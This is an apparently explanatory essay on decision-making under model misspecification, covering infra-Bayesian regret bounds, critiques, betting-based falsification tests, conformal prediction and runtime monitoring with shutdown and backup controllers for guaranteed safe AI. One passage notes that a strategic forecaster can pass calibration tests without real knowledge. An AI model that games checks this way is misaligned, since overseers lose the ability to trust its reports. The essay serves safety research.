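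In the bandit, suppose the agent forecasts that arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.3 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. The original hypothesis allows this forecast and guarantees 0.4, so each pull of arm 1 falls short of the guarantee by 0.1 on average. The stronger hypothesis guarantees 0.6, so each pull of arm 2 falls short by 0.2. But the stronger hypothesis also predicts that arm 1 gives a reward with probability at least 0.6. The squared distance between 0.3 and 0.6 is about 0.047, so a pull of arm 1 is informative. With γ = 100, the best choice is to pull arm 1 about 4.3% of the time. The coefficient is then about 0.0043 per round, whichever hypothesis is true.

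Appel and Kosoy's algorithm makes this trade-off in every round. In their main theorem, regret is at most

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T),

where β limits the total error of the forecasts, α limits how much they overestimate rewards, and δ is the chance that those limits fail. The function dec(ε) is a version of the coefficient that uses the best γ for a given level of forecast error ε. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε, the first term grows only with √T. For the bandit forecast above, it is about 1.3ε. If it shrinks more slowly than any power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below a fixed power of T smaller than T itself.

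### Forecasts from a betting market

A Bayesian mixture can't provide these forecasts directly, because a robust model doesn't give each observation a single probability. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm instead simulates a prediction market with one bettor for each model. Each bettor bets against the market's forecast whenever its model rules that forecast out. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a model is true and the forecasts keep straying from it, its bettor reliably profits. This can't continue for long, because no bettor can own more than the total.

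For a finite class H of robust models, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total squared Hellinger distance between the forecasts and any true model is therefore at most ln(2|H|/δ), however long the market runs. With 2^20 models and δ = 1%, the bound is about 19.2. This bound is the counterpart of the ln(1/w) bound for Bayesian mixtures, but it only requires the truth to stay within one model's credal sets.

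In the guardrail example, suppose two robust models put the risk of harm at 0.01% and 1%, and neither predicts the routine signal. The true risk is 1%, so the second model is true, unlike theory B. With probability at least 99%, the total squared distance between the market's forecasts and the second model never exceeds 6. Each forecast that puts the risk at 0.01% adds about 0.004, so the market can make that mistake fewer than 1,500 times. At a 1% risk, those mistakes could still lead to about 15 accidents.

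Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. For example, a forecast of 0.9 is fully consistent with a model in which an arm pays at least 0.7 on average, even if the arm always pays 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. This bettor limits the total overestimate α to a multiple of √T.

### Reinforcement learning with robust models

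A robot may be able to predict its own movements and those of the objects it handles, but not the people around it. Appel and Kosoy suggest describing the robot's movements and the objects with fixed probabilities and the people with sets of probabilities. In a robust Markov decision process, each state and action has a credal set (a set of probability distributions) over rewards and next states, and the environment can follow a different distribution from that set each time.

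For problems with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, they prove a regret bound of order

H · √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Rewards are scaled so that no policy can guarantee more than 1 per episode. With 10 states, four actions and 10 steps, and a constant factor of 1, the bound falls to an average of 0.1 per episode after about 40 million episodes. An earlier bound grew with T^(2/3), so for long runs this is a clear improvement.

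The class includes every robust process of this size, so the agent doesn't need to know in advance which rewards and transitions are predictable. But it must observe which state it is in, and its list of states must be complete. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T in this setting.

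### Bandits with infinitely many actions

When a robust bandit has only a few arms, a standard adversarial bandit algorithm is enough, because it gets nearly as much reward as the best single arm would have, which is at least the maximin value. The theory of robust bandits adds more when there are infinitely many arms and rewards don't change smoothly from one arm to the next.

Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. People in one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, and the road to each crosses a third road at a junction with lights. The average number of trips from the neighbourhood is unknown but fixed, as is the average number on the third road. The split between the beach and the cinema can change unpredictably, even in response to the lights.

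Suppose there are 600 trips from the neighbourhood and 400 on the third road. If every light is green for 60 seconds and red for 60, drivers wait a total of 350 minutes however the neighbourhood trips divide between the beach and the cinema. If the beach road instead gets 80 seconds of green and 40 of red, and the cinema road gets the reverse, drivers wait 289 minutes if everyone goes to the beach but 489 if everyone goes to the cinema. Equal times are therefore the safer of these two settings. A learner that knew only the form of the model would have to find the two averages while choosing among infinitely many settings.

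Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and picks the one with the highest maximin value. It then repeats that hypothesis's best action until the results narrow the set enough. For hypotheses that impose linear equations on the average outcome, its regret is of order √N over N rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, but it grows with the square of the number of unknown parameters. Appel and Kosoy reduced this growth from quadratic to linear.

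Both bounds get worse when a hypothesis's equations only just touch the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the average outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, the reward is the point's horizontal position, and a hypothesis fixes its height. At a height of 0.98, the worst reward is about −0.2, and at 0.995 it is about −0.1. A small error in estimating the height can therefore cause a much larger error in the reward the hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy also found that regret bounds are often poor for hypotheses that set only a minimum for the average reward.

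### Predicting more than one label

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the same idea to labels. Each hypothesis allows one or more labels for a case, and the learner can also predict several. A prediction is correct if it includes the actual label and contains only labels that the true hypothesis allows. If the true hypothesis allows "safe" and "uncertain" for a case, predicting all three of "safe", "uncertain" and "unsafe" is a mistake because it includes "unsafe", even though the actual label must be among the three.

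For any hypothesis class, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes over N cases is constant, of order √N, or of order N, up to logarithmic factors. With a constant factor of 1, a √N bound allows about 1,000 mistakes in a million cases.

### Which of these problems can a computer solve?

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case of robust linear bandits. The possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and the reward is linear. Under each hypothesis, the average outcome satisfies some unknown linear equations that depend on the action.

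The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of actions and average outcomes that it has learned to expect. The ellipsoid starts small, so it covers few bad outcomes and the algorithm overestimates what each action guarantees. The algorithm plays the most promising action repeatedly. If the average outcome falls too far outside the ellipsoid, the algorithm enlarges it and chooses again. Each enlargement adds substantially to the ellipsoid's volume, so the number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

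Their first version played each action for a fixed number of rounds and had regret of order T^(2/3). GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T with an algorithm that stops as soon as the results are surprising enough. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that lowers the regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P equals NP. It becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, instead of a ball. This is a natural case because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the actions form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces.

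In these cases, finding the action with the best guarantee is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding that action is easy but learning the hypothesis is still computationally hard.

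## What does infra-Bayesianism still assume, and what does it cost?

Infra-Bayesianism still assumes a weaker form of realizability. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound covers an environment only if the class contains at least one robust model whose credal sets always include the real distribution of the next observation.

### True but too wide

Suppose a machine earns 1 each time it runs but loses 100 if it has an accident. The risk of an accident varies unpredictably between 0.5% and 0.8% per run. Leaving the machine off earns 0.

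| Range the model allows for the risk | Is the model true? | Worst-case value of a run | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 0.7% | No | 0.3 | Runs the machine |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | Yes | 0.1 | Runs the machine |
| 0% to 2% | Yes | −1 | Leaves it off |
| 0% to 100% | Yes, whatever the risk | −99 | Leaves it off |

The first model gives the strongest guarantee, but the agent can't rely on it because the model is false. The last two models are true but too wide to justify running the machine, even though it is worth running.

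A designer can always ensure that the class contains a true model by adding one that allows any outcome after any action. But this model guarantees only the worst possible outcome and gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Infra-Bayesianism therefore still has to assume that the class contains a true model narrow enough to give a useful guarantee.

A class with several ranges can lose its guarantee gradually. If the risk were a steady 1.5%, the second model would be false but the third would still be true, and an agent that learned this would switch the machine off. However, the agent would need roughly 1,400 runs, including about 20 accidents, to reject a maximum risk of 0.9% with 99% confidence.

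### Right often enough, but not where it matters

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi concluded that infra-Bayesianism's general performance guarantees were "pretty weak", though he thought the theory might be a step in the right direction. His shorter *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) gives an example in which an agent guesses the next bit of a sequence. Suppose the bit is 0 at every position divisible by a perfect square greater than 1, and 1 everywhere else. The agent's hypotheses are all finite-state machines, and no such machine produces this sequence for long.

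An ordinary learner can have low regret on every hypothesis in its class and still follow an absurd extra rule that makes it guess the wrong bit whenever the sequence so far matches a certain pattern. The rule adds almost no expected regret because the pattern is so unlikely under every hypothesis. But the real sequence matches the pattern, so the learner is wrong every time, even on every fourth bit, which is always 0.

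An infra-Bayesian class can include the partial law "every fourth bit is 0". Matolcsi imagines an adversary called Murphy, who foresees every guess and controls all the other bits. An agent that knows the law can still guarantee one correct guess in four, so an agent with low regret against it must get at least about a quarter of the bits right, though not necessarily the fourth bits. Suppose the true sequence has a 1 at every position not divisible by a square greater than 1, and a 0 everywhere else. An agent that always guesses 1 then gets every fourth bit wrong but is right about 61% of the time. Adding similar laws for multiples of 9, 25 and so on raises the guarantee only towards 39%.

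Matolcsi would have preferred a proof that the agent learns the fourth bits, but reports Kosoy's view that particular guesses matter only as a means to overall success. A reply in the comments adds that a wrong guess on one bit might make others easier to predict.

This is a good answer if all mistakes are equally bad, but in a safety problem they usually aren't. The designer can account for this by giving worse mistakes a higher loss. If a mistake on a fourth bit adds 100 to the loss and any other mistake adds 1, the law guarantees a loss of at most 3 per four bits. Always guessing 1 would lose at least 100, so low regret rules it out.

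The example is also less damaging to Bayesian prediction than to ordinary regret guarantees, because a Bayesian mixture wouldn't follow the absurd rule. Matolcsi cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that if every even bit of a sequence follows a simple rule and the odd bits are arbitrary, Solomonoff's predictor eventually gives the correct even bits a probability close to 1. When Matolcsi wrote, nobody knew whether the predictor would also learn the right probability if the even bits were random with a fixed bias.

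An agent that also acts can be misled in other ways. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of rewards if the agent keeps taking an action that lowers its reward. The promise is false, and it is followed by a new message with an apology and another promise. With a suitable prior, this deceives a Bayes-optimal agent for a substantial share of its life, and it can deceive an infra-Bayes-optimal agent too. The prior has to be contrived, and Matolcsi thinks a preference for simple hypotheses might solve the problem in both theories.

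### Touching the hot stove

In Matolcsi's best-known objection, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything its hypotheses leave open. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin, which together are worth more to it than avoiding a burn. None of its hypotheses explains this good luck, and its guarantee no longer rules out touching the stove.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose unexplained luck adds between 0 and 1 units of reward each day, and touching the stove subtracts 0.1. The agent's only model is that the stove always burns, so the most it can guarantee is 0 per day, by leaving the stove alone. Suppose the agent touches the stove whenever it has at least 0.1 left over from earlier luck. Its total never falls below 0, so this policy has no regret against the model in any environment. If luck averages 0.5 per day, the agent burns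 its hand almost every day.

Kosoy replied in the comments that an agent might touch the stove to explore, as early chemists did with dangerous substances. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring the stove. Kosoy then accepted that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching it, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't do so. Such an algorithm picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy under that hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

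She also looked for a stricter requirement, and first proposed that the agent should converge to a policy that is still optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. She withdrew this idea because a broad law and a narrower one can both be true without any policy being optimal for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough class may never finish learning that the stove always burns, since touching it could always have some undiscovered benefit.

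Kosoy's point about natural algorithms is plausible, but Matolcsi is right about the theorem, and a safety guarantee has to rest on what someone has proved. Excluding the wasteful policy would require proving something about a particular algorithm or adding a narrower true law.

Matolcsi considers laws of the second kind, which limit how bad unexplained events can be on average. In the stove example, a law that luck averages at least 0.45 per day over every 100 days would exclude daily burns, because with them the average is only 0.4. But if good and bad luck come in longer and longer runs, every law with a fixed window is eventually false. A law about the agent's whole life has a different problem. If a stove might burn the agent for half its life and then turn things to gold, the agent would have to be burned for half its life to find out.

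Kosoy is more optimistic that a rich and tractable class exists. She argues that a compute-limited version of Solomonoff's prior almost works, and that deep learning shows simple algorithms can succeed in many domains. Deep learning's success is evidence that useful regularities are learnable, but it doesn't show that a class contains laws narrow enough to prevent a particular harm.

They also disagreed about how much the theory had achieved. In the comments on the shorter post, Matolcsi distinguishes "internal" results, which develop the theory's own tools, from "external" ones, which answer questions people had already asked. He counts Newcomb's problem as external but bandit bounds as internal. Kosoy replies that bandit bounds are steps towards guarantees for much more capable agents.

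The later regret bounds are progress on learning speed, although *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which announces the 2025 results, calls them "not quite as tight" as those for ordinary models. The later bounds still measure regret against the maximin value, so they don't resolve the stove objection.

The theory may also limit what an agent can value. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory, requires an agent to act as if no event had negative value. Under this requirement, called the monotonicity principle, the agent could never count creating suffering as worse than creating nothing. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023), Matolcsi argues that ordinary infra-Bayesianism has the same consequence under some reasonable extra assumptions. The regret bounds don't need those assumptions, so this is an objection only to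 one way of extending the theory.

### A bandit with a trap

Aryal and colleagues used a two-armed bandit to test the value of assuming the worst. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm is also a trap that occasionally gives −1,000, while a safe world has no trap.

The published regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. With those values, a pull of that arm earns 0.4 more than a pull of the other arm but carries an expected loss of 10 from catastrophe, so it is worse by 9.6 on average.

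All the agents start with even odds on which arm is better. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and picks the arm with the better worst case across the two kinds of world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
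| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.65 | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Thompson sampling barely helped when the prior was badly wrong, with a catastrophe rate of 0.645 and a median regret of 595.

In mostly risky worlds, the Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled the trapped arm about 64 times in the median run. Each pull without a catastrophe made it slightly more confident that the world was safe. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It avoided the arm that seemed better, so it learned almost nothing about whether that arm was trapped.

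A Bayesian can be careful here without an accurate prior. Once it knows which arm is better, it will avoid that arm if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%, because the expected loss then exceeds 0.4 per pull. So a prior of 5% or 50% would have been enough. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold would be 0.04%, and even the 1% prior would have made the agent cautious.

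Every agent's hypothesis class included both kinds of world, so the experiment tested a wrong prior rather than a class that lacks the true world. Putting the trap on the worse arm, which none of the hypotheses allows, would test the second case. Because assuming the worst protects an agent only against dangers that its hypotheses allow, the infra-Bayesian agent would avoid the harmless better arm and keep pulling the trapped one, with about a 63% chance of a catastrophe in 100 pulls. The Bayesian agent that wrongly expected a safe world would mostly choose the better arm and do well.

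### Other ways to hedge against a wrong model

Other decision rules also protect against misspecification by considering bad cases near a model. Robust Markov decision processes usually do this with a ball of distributions around a central model. The economists Lars Peter Hansen, Massimo Marinacci and co-authors instead allow departures from a set of models but penalize them. In a version Giacomo Lanzani published in 2025, the degree of protection depends on how well the models have fit past data.

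| Rule | What the modeller has to supply |
|---|---|
| Robust Markov decision process with a fixed ball | A central model, often a simulator, and a radius |
| Hansen, Marinacci and co-authors | A set of models and a penalty for departing from them |
| Lanzani | A set of models, a prior over them, and a rule for how quickly unexplained data increase the hedge |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A class of credal-set hypotheses, at least one of them both true and narrow enough |

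In the guardrail example, theory A's forecast for the risk of harm was 0.01%, but the true risk was 1%. A ball of radius 0.04 nats around A's forecast, measured by the KL divergence from the alternative to A, includes risks up to 1.08%, so it contains the true risk. With a radius of 0.01 nats, it would reach only 0.38% and miss the true risk. The designer has to choose the radius without knowing the true risk.

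Appel and Kosoy note that most work on learning in such processes assumes the agent trains on the central model, typically in a simulator, and then has to handle the whole ball of models around it. This requires an accurate simulator and realizability for the simulator. Their agent instead learns from the real environment, and its credal sets can have any convex shape.

The economists' penalty rule has no fixed boundary. In a common form, the value of an action is the minimum, over all distributions p, of

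expected reward under p + θ · (KL divergence from p to the nearest model),

where a smaller θ means more caution. Suppose an action earns 1 but causes a loss of 1,000 if harm occurs, and theory A is the only model. A's own expected value for the action is 0.9. With θ = 200, the rule values it at −1.9 and rejects it, because the worst case has a risk of about 1.5%. With θ = 1,000, the value is 0.83 and the rule accepts the action, although its true value is −9.

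This rule gives weight to rare catastrophes because a small change in KL divergence can make one much more likely. But if every model assigns zero probability to a harm, any distribution that allows it has an infinite penalty, so the rule ignores that harm whatever the value of θ.

Lanzani's rule adjusts the amount of hedging based on the data, which avoids needless caution when the models are good. But when harms are rare, the adjustment can come too late. If the true risk is 1% per run, there is a 61% chance that the first 50 runs will pass without an accident. Theory A fits such a record almost perfectly, so the agent has little reason to hedge before the first accident.

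## Can a system tell that the truth is missing from its class?

Lanzani's rule makes an agent more cautious when its models fit past data badly, so the rule needs a measure of fit. Posterior weights can't provide one, because they sum to 1 however badly every hypothesis predicts. Gelman and Shalizi's *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) describes the Bayesian agent as certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The statistician who built the agent isn't certain of this and has to check the model from outside.

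### Predictive checks

Gelman and Shalizi recommend simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. One of their own models of US voters let states differ in overall support for Republicans but assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the survey responses showed that this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

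A check finds only the kind of misfit it measures. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails, and a learner applies Laplace's rule to 100 tosses. Simulations from the fitted model contain about 50 heads, as the real data do, so counting heads reveals nothing wrong. But the simulations switch between heads and tails about 49 times, give or take 5, while the real sequence switches 99 times.

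### Betting against a hypothesis

A betting test keeps a running score of how badly a hypothesis fits the data and limits the chance of a false alarm. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a bettor who starts with $1 and reinvests everything before each observation, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true.

Suppose the hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.3, but the coin is fair and the bettor uses 0.5. Each head multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. If the hypothesis were true, the average factor would be exactly 1. Because the coin is fair, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.087 nats per toss on average, which is the KL divergence from the fair coin to the hypothesis. At that rate, the bettor reaches $100 after about 53 tosses.

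If the hypothesis is true, the bettor has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, by the same Ville's inequality that kept the true theory in the guardrail's top set. This limit holds no matter when or why the bettor stops. A system that monitors its own model has to test it after every observation, and an ordinary significance test used this way rejects true hypotheses far too often.

The 53 tosses are only an average. In about one run in seven, a fair coin lands heads 22 times or fewer in 53 tosses, and the bettor then has at most $2.24.

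The bettor's forecasts must also be better than those of the hypothesis being tested. A bettor who puts the fair coin's chance of heads at 0.2 loses money on average, even though the hypothesis is false. One who starts without knowing the bias and forecasts by Laplace's rule reaches $100 after about 76 tosses if half of them are heads.

### Betting against a whole class

Refuting a class requires evidence against every hypothesis in it. Ramdas and colleagues have the bettor play a separate game against each hypothesis, using the same data, and take the lowest wealth as the score. If one of the hypotheses is true, the score can't exceed the wealth in the game against it, so the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100.

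If a coin is fair and the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.8, the score reaches $100 after about 62 tosses at its average growth rate. With hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.6, it takes about 380 tosses. Bayesian updating would never reject either class.

The separate games are necessary here because a fair toss is a mixture of the two hypotheses, with weights of 60% on 0.3 and 40% on 0.8. Any bet on one toss that makes no average profit under either hypothesis therefore makes none with a fair coin. Bets on pairs of tosses avoid this problem, because no mixture of the two hypotheses gives both "two heads" and "two tails" a probability of one quarter. Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023), in *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses*, prove a general version of this result. For a class consisting of finitely many distributions and all their mixtures,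 the truth is outside the class exactly when some bet makes no average profit under any distribution in the class but has positive expected log growth under the truth.

That theorem guarantees that a suitable bet exists, but someone still has to find it, and that takes an idea from outside the class. Suppose the class contains every possible bias, and the coin alternates between heads and tails. A bettor who starts with $1 and gives each switch a probability of 0.9 has $104 after nine tosses, even when the bets are scored against the bias that fits those tosses best. Under the same scoring, a bettor who uses a fixed mixture of the class's own hypotheses can never have more than $1, because an average of their probabilities can't exceed the highest one.

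A larger class is also harder to refute. If every possible sequence has a hypothesis in the class that predicts it with certainty, some hypothesis always fits perfectly and the score never exceeds $1. *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) shows that expanding a Bayesian model can make it harder to reject with predictive checks.

Forecasts need extra scrutiny when the system making them is trying to pass a test. A calibration test checks, for example, whether it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. According to *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), a strategic forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test and many others, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

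### What no test can see

All these tests use only existing data. Suppose one furnace is safe at every setting from 0.3 upwards, and another only from 0.3 to 0.6. If engineers test only settings below 0.6, every possible set of results has the same probability for both furnaces. So if a test of the threshold class has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm on the first furnace, it also has at most a 1% chance of raising an alarm on the second, however many results it uses, and passing it gives no reason to run the furnace at 0.9.

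The world can also change after the test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver intervening. This is good evidence of a low failure rate under the same conditions, but human drivers might become more aggressive around such cars after getting used to them.

Ruling out the second furnace requires either a test above 0.6 or an assumption, such as realizability, that connects the tested settings to the untested ones.

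### Learners that certify or reject

Testable learning with distribution shift makes a learner check whether its training data are relevant to new cases. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new cases. It must either reject the batch or return a rule, subject to two conditions:

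- If it returns a rule, that rule's error rate on the new distribution is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If the new cases come from the training distribution, it accepts them with probability at least 1 − δ.

One method finds the cases on which nearly correct rules could still disagree, and accepts the new data if few of its cases are among them. For example, if a furnace learner has narrowed its threshold to between 0.28 and 0.31, it can accept a batch with 0.5% of settings in that range and reject one with 40%. Another method compares the averages of the inputs, their squares and their products in the two datasets, and rejects the new data if these differ too much.

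The basic guarantee assumes that one rule in the class labels both the training data and the new cases correctly. If the furnace is unsafe above 0.6, no threshold does this. The first method would still accept a batch of settings near 0.9, because all the remaining thresholds agree there. The second would probably reject it, since the average setting has changed. But if the settings stay the same and someone changes the fuel, which the learner can't observe, both methods will accept the batch even if the new fuel makes every setting dangerous.

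Klivans and colleagues also prove bounds for misspecified classes. These depend on λ, the lowest sum of training error and new error that any single rule in the class achieves. One general theorem limits the new error to 32λ + ε, which is uninformative once λ exceeds about 3%. To show that some dependence on λ is unavoidable, they compare a world where the new labels follow the training rule with one where every new label is reversed. The learner receives the same information in both, so if it accepts and is right in the first, it also accepts in the second and is wrong almost everywhere. They call this case contrived, but the fuel example shows how something similar could happen.

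*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) splits the bound on the new error into two parts. The learner can estimate one part from its data, but it generally can't estimate the other, λ, without new labels. The bound is also tighter than the earlier standard one. If the two distributions are the same and the best rule errs 5% of the time, λ is 10%, and the bound falls from 15% plus ε to 10% plus ε.

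Certification can also take much more data than ordinary learning. For monotone rules on d yes/no features, where switching a feature on can never change the label from yes to no, Klivans and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) training or test examples when d is large. With 1,000 features, the formula gives about a trillion. The bound holds even when the class contains the true rule.

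*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner that can only reject whole batches can be converted efficiently into one that rejects individual cases, as in Goldwasser and co-authors' model. The conversion requires no assumption about how the cases are distributed, but a rule in the class must still produce the labels. The equivalence also implies that learning even simple linear rules efficiently probably requires either assumptions about the training distribution or extra information. For linear rules, it is enough to let the learner request labels for cases it chooses.

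### Guarantees from exchangeability

Conformal prediction relies on exchangeability instead of realizability. Suppose an engineer has a model of any kind that forecasts a furnace's temperature, and 99 measurements that were not used to fit it. The engineer finds the 95th smallest of the model's 99 absolute errors on these measurements. The prediction interval for a new case is the model's forecast plus or minus that error.

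If the 99 measurements and the new case are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the 95 smallest with probability at least 95%. A bad model gives wide intervals, but the guarantee still holds. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) emphasises that the guarantee holds for any distribution and any number of measurements.

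Exchangeability can fail too. A learner whose own actions change what it sees next usually violates it, and *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) notes that real data often violate it as well. Past data can sometimes reveal a violation, but they can't show that the next case will resemble the earlier ones.

The 95% is also only an average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that the method can systematically miss more often in one subgroup than in another. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the distribution. With continuous inputs, attempting this would make the predictions uselessly wide.

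An engineer can calibrate separately for a few large groups if each has enough data. A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 measurements per group, and a guarantee that the interval misses at most once in a million cases takes at least 999,999. With fewer measurements, the interval has to include every possible outcome.

### Monitoring a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier proves that a system meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. Whether the proof holds in reality depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 per step, a property proved for 1,000 steps is guaranteed only a 37% chance of holding in reality.

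They therefore suggest monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if the world model appears wrong. Disabling a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so the car also needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. They also suggest letting the system operate only for limited periods, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

An alarm is useless once it is too late to intervene, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends giving each monitored condition a threshold, a required response and a deadline. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 60 metres to brake, and an obstacle is 80 metres away. The alarm has to come within two-thirds of a second. A betting test that checks 10 forecasts per second and gains 0.087 nats from each takes about 5.3 seconds to reach its $100 alarm threshold, by which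 time the car has travelled 159 metres. Lowering the threshold to $10 shortens this to 2.6 seconds, which is still too long, and raises the limit on false alarms from 1% to 10%.

An early alarm may also concern an error that doesn't matter for safety. In the guardrail example, theory B was right about the 1% risk of harm but wrong about the frequency of a routine signal. A bettor who knows the true frequency refutes B after about 53 rounds. Theory A predicted the signal correctly but put the risk of harm at 0.01%, so only accidents can expose its error. A bettor who uses the true risk loses about 1% of their wealth in each round without an accident and multiplies it by 100 in a round with one. They need at least two accidents to reach $100, unless the first round brings one. Near misses might give an earlier warning, but only if the designer knows which events make an accident more likely.

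Some errors produce no warning. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that calibrating a model's probabilities can't make up for missing variables or a wrong structure. The imitator that couldn't see the warning light, for example, could be perfectly calibrated about how often the driver brakes. The paper recommends checking at run time whether the model applies and whether a backup is still feasible, and using a safety filter with its own assumptions.

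The backup controller must not rely on the model whose failure triggered the alarm. Suppose a car starts to skid on ice because its model assumes a dry road. Braking from 30 metres per second may take 300 metres on ice, so a backup that uses the same model's stopping distance of 60 metres will fail too. To stop within 80 metres on ice, the car must start braking at no more than about 15 metres per second. Long before any alarm, the backup therefore limits how fast the main controller can drive. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for a self-driving car gives the backup a smaller safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

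The furnace has an easier fallback, because turning it off is safe whatever the true rule is. A fallback that hands control to a person works only if that person is available in time. The monitor can also fail, for example because its threshold is wrong or its connection is lost, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends keeping some protection on the machine itself.

After an alarm, engineers may correct the model or let the system adapt. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that successful adaptation doesn't show that an earlier safety claim still holds, and finds little direct evidence that anyone can recertify continuously updated systems automatically. In the furnace example, engineers who discover that 0.8 is unsafe can replace the thresholds with rules of the form "safe between a and b". These rules fit all seven results, but they would still be wrong if the furnace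 had a second dangerous range between 0.44 and 0.58, where nobody has tested it.
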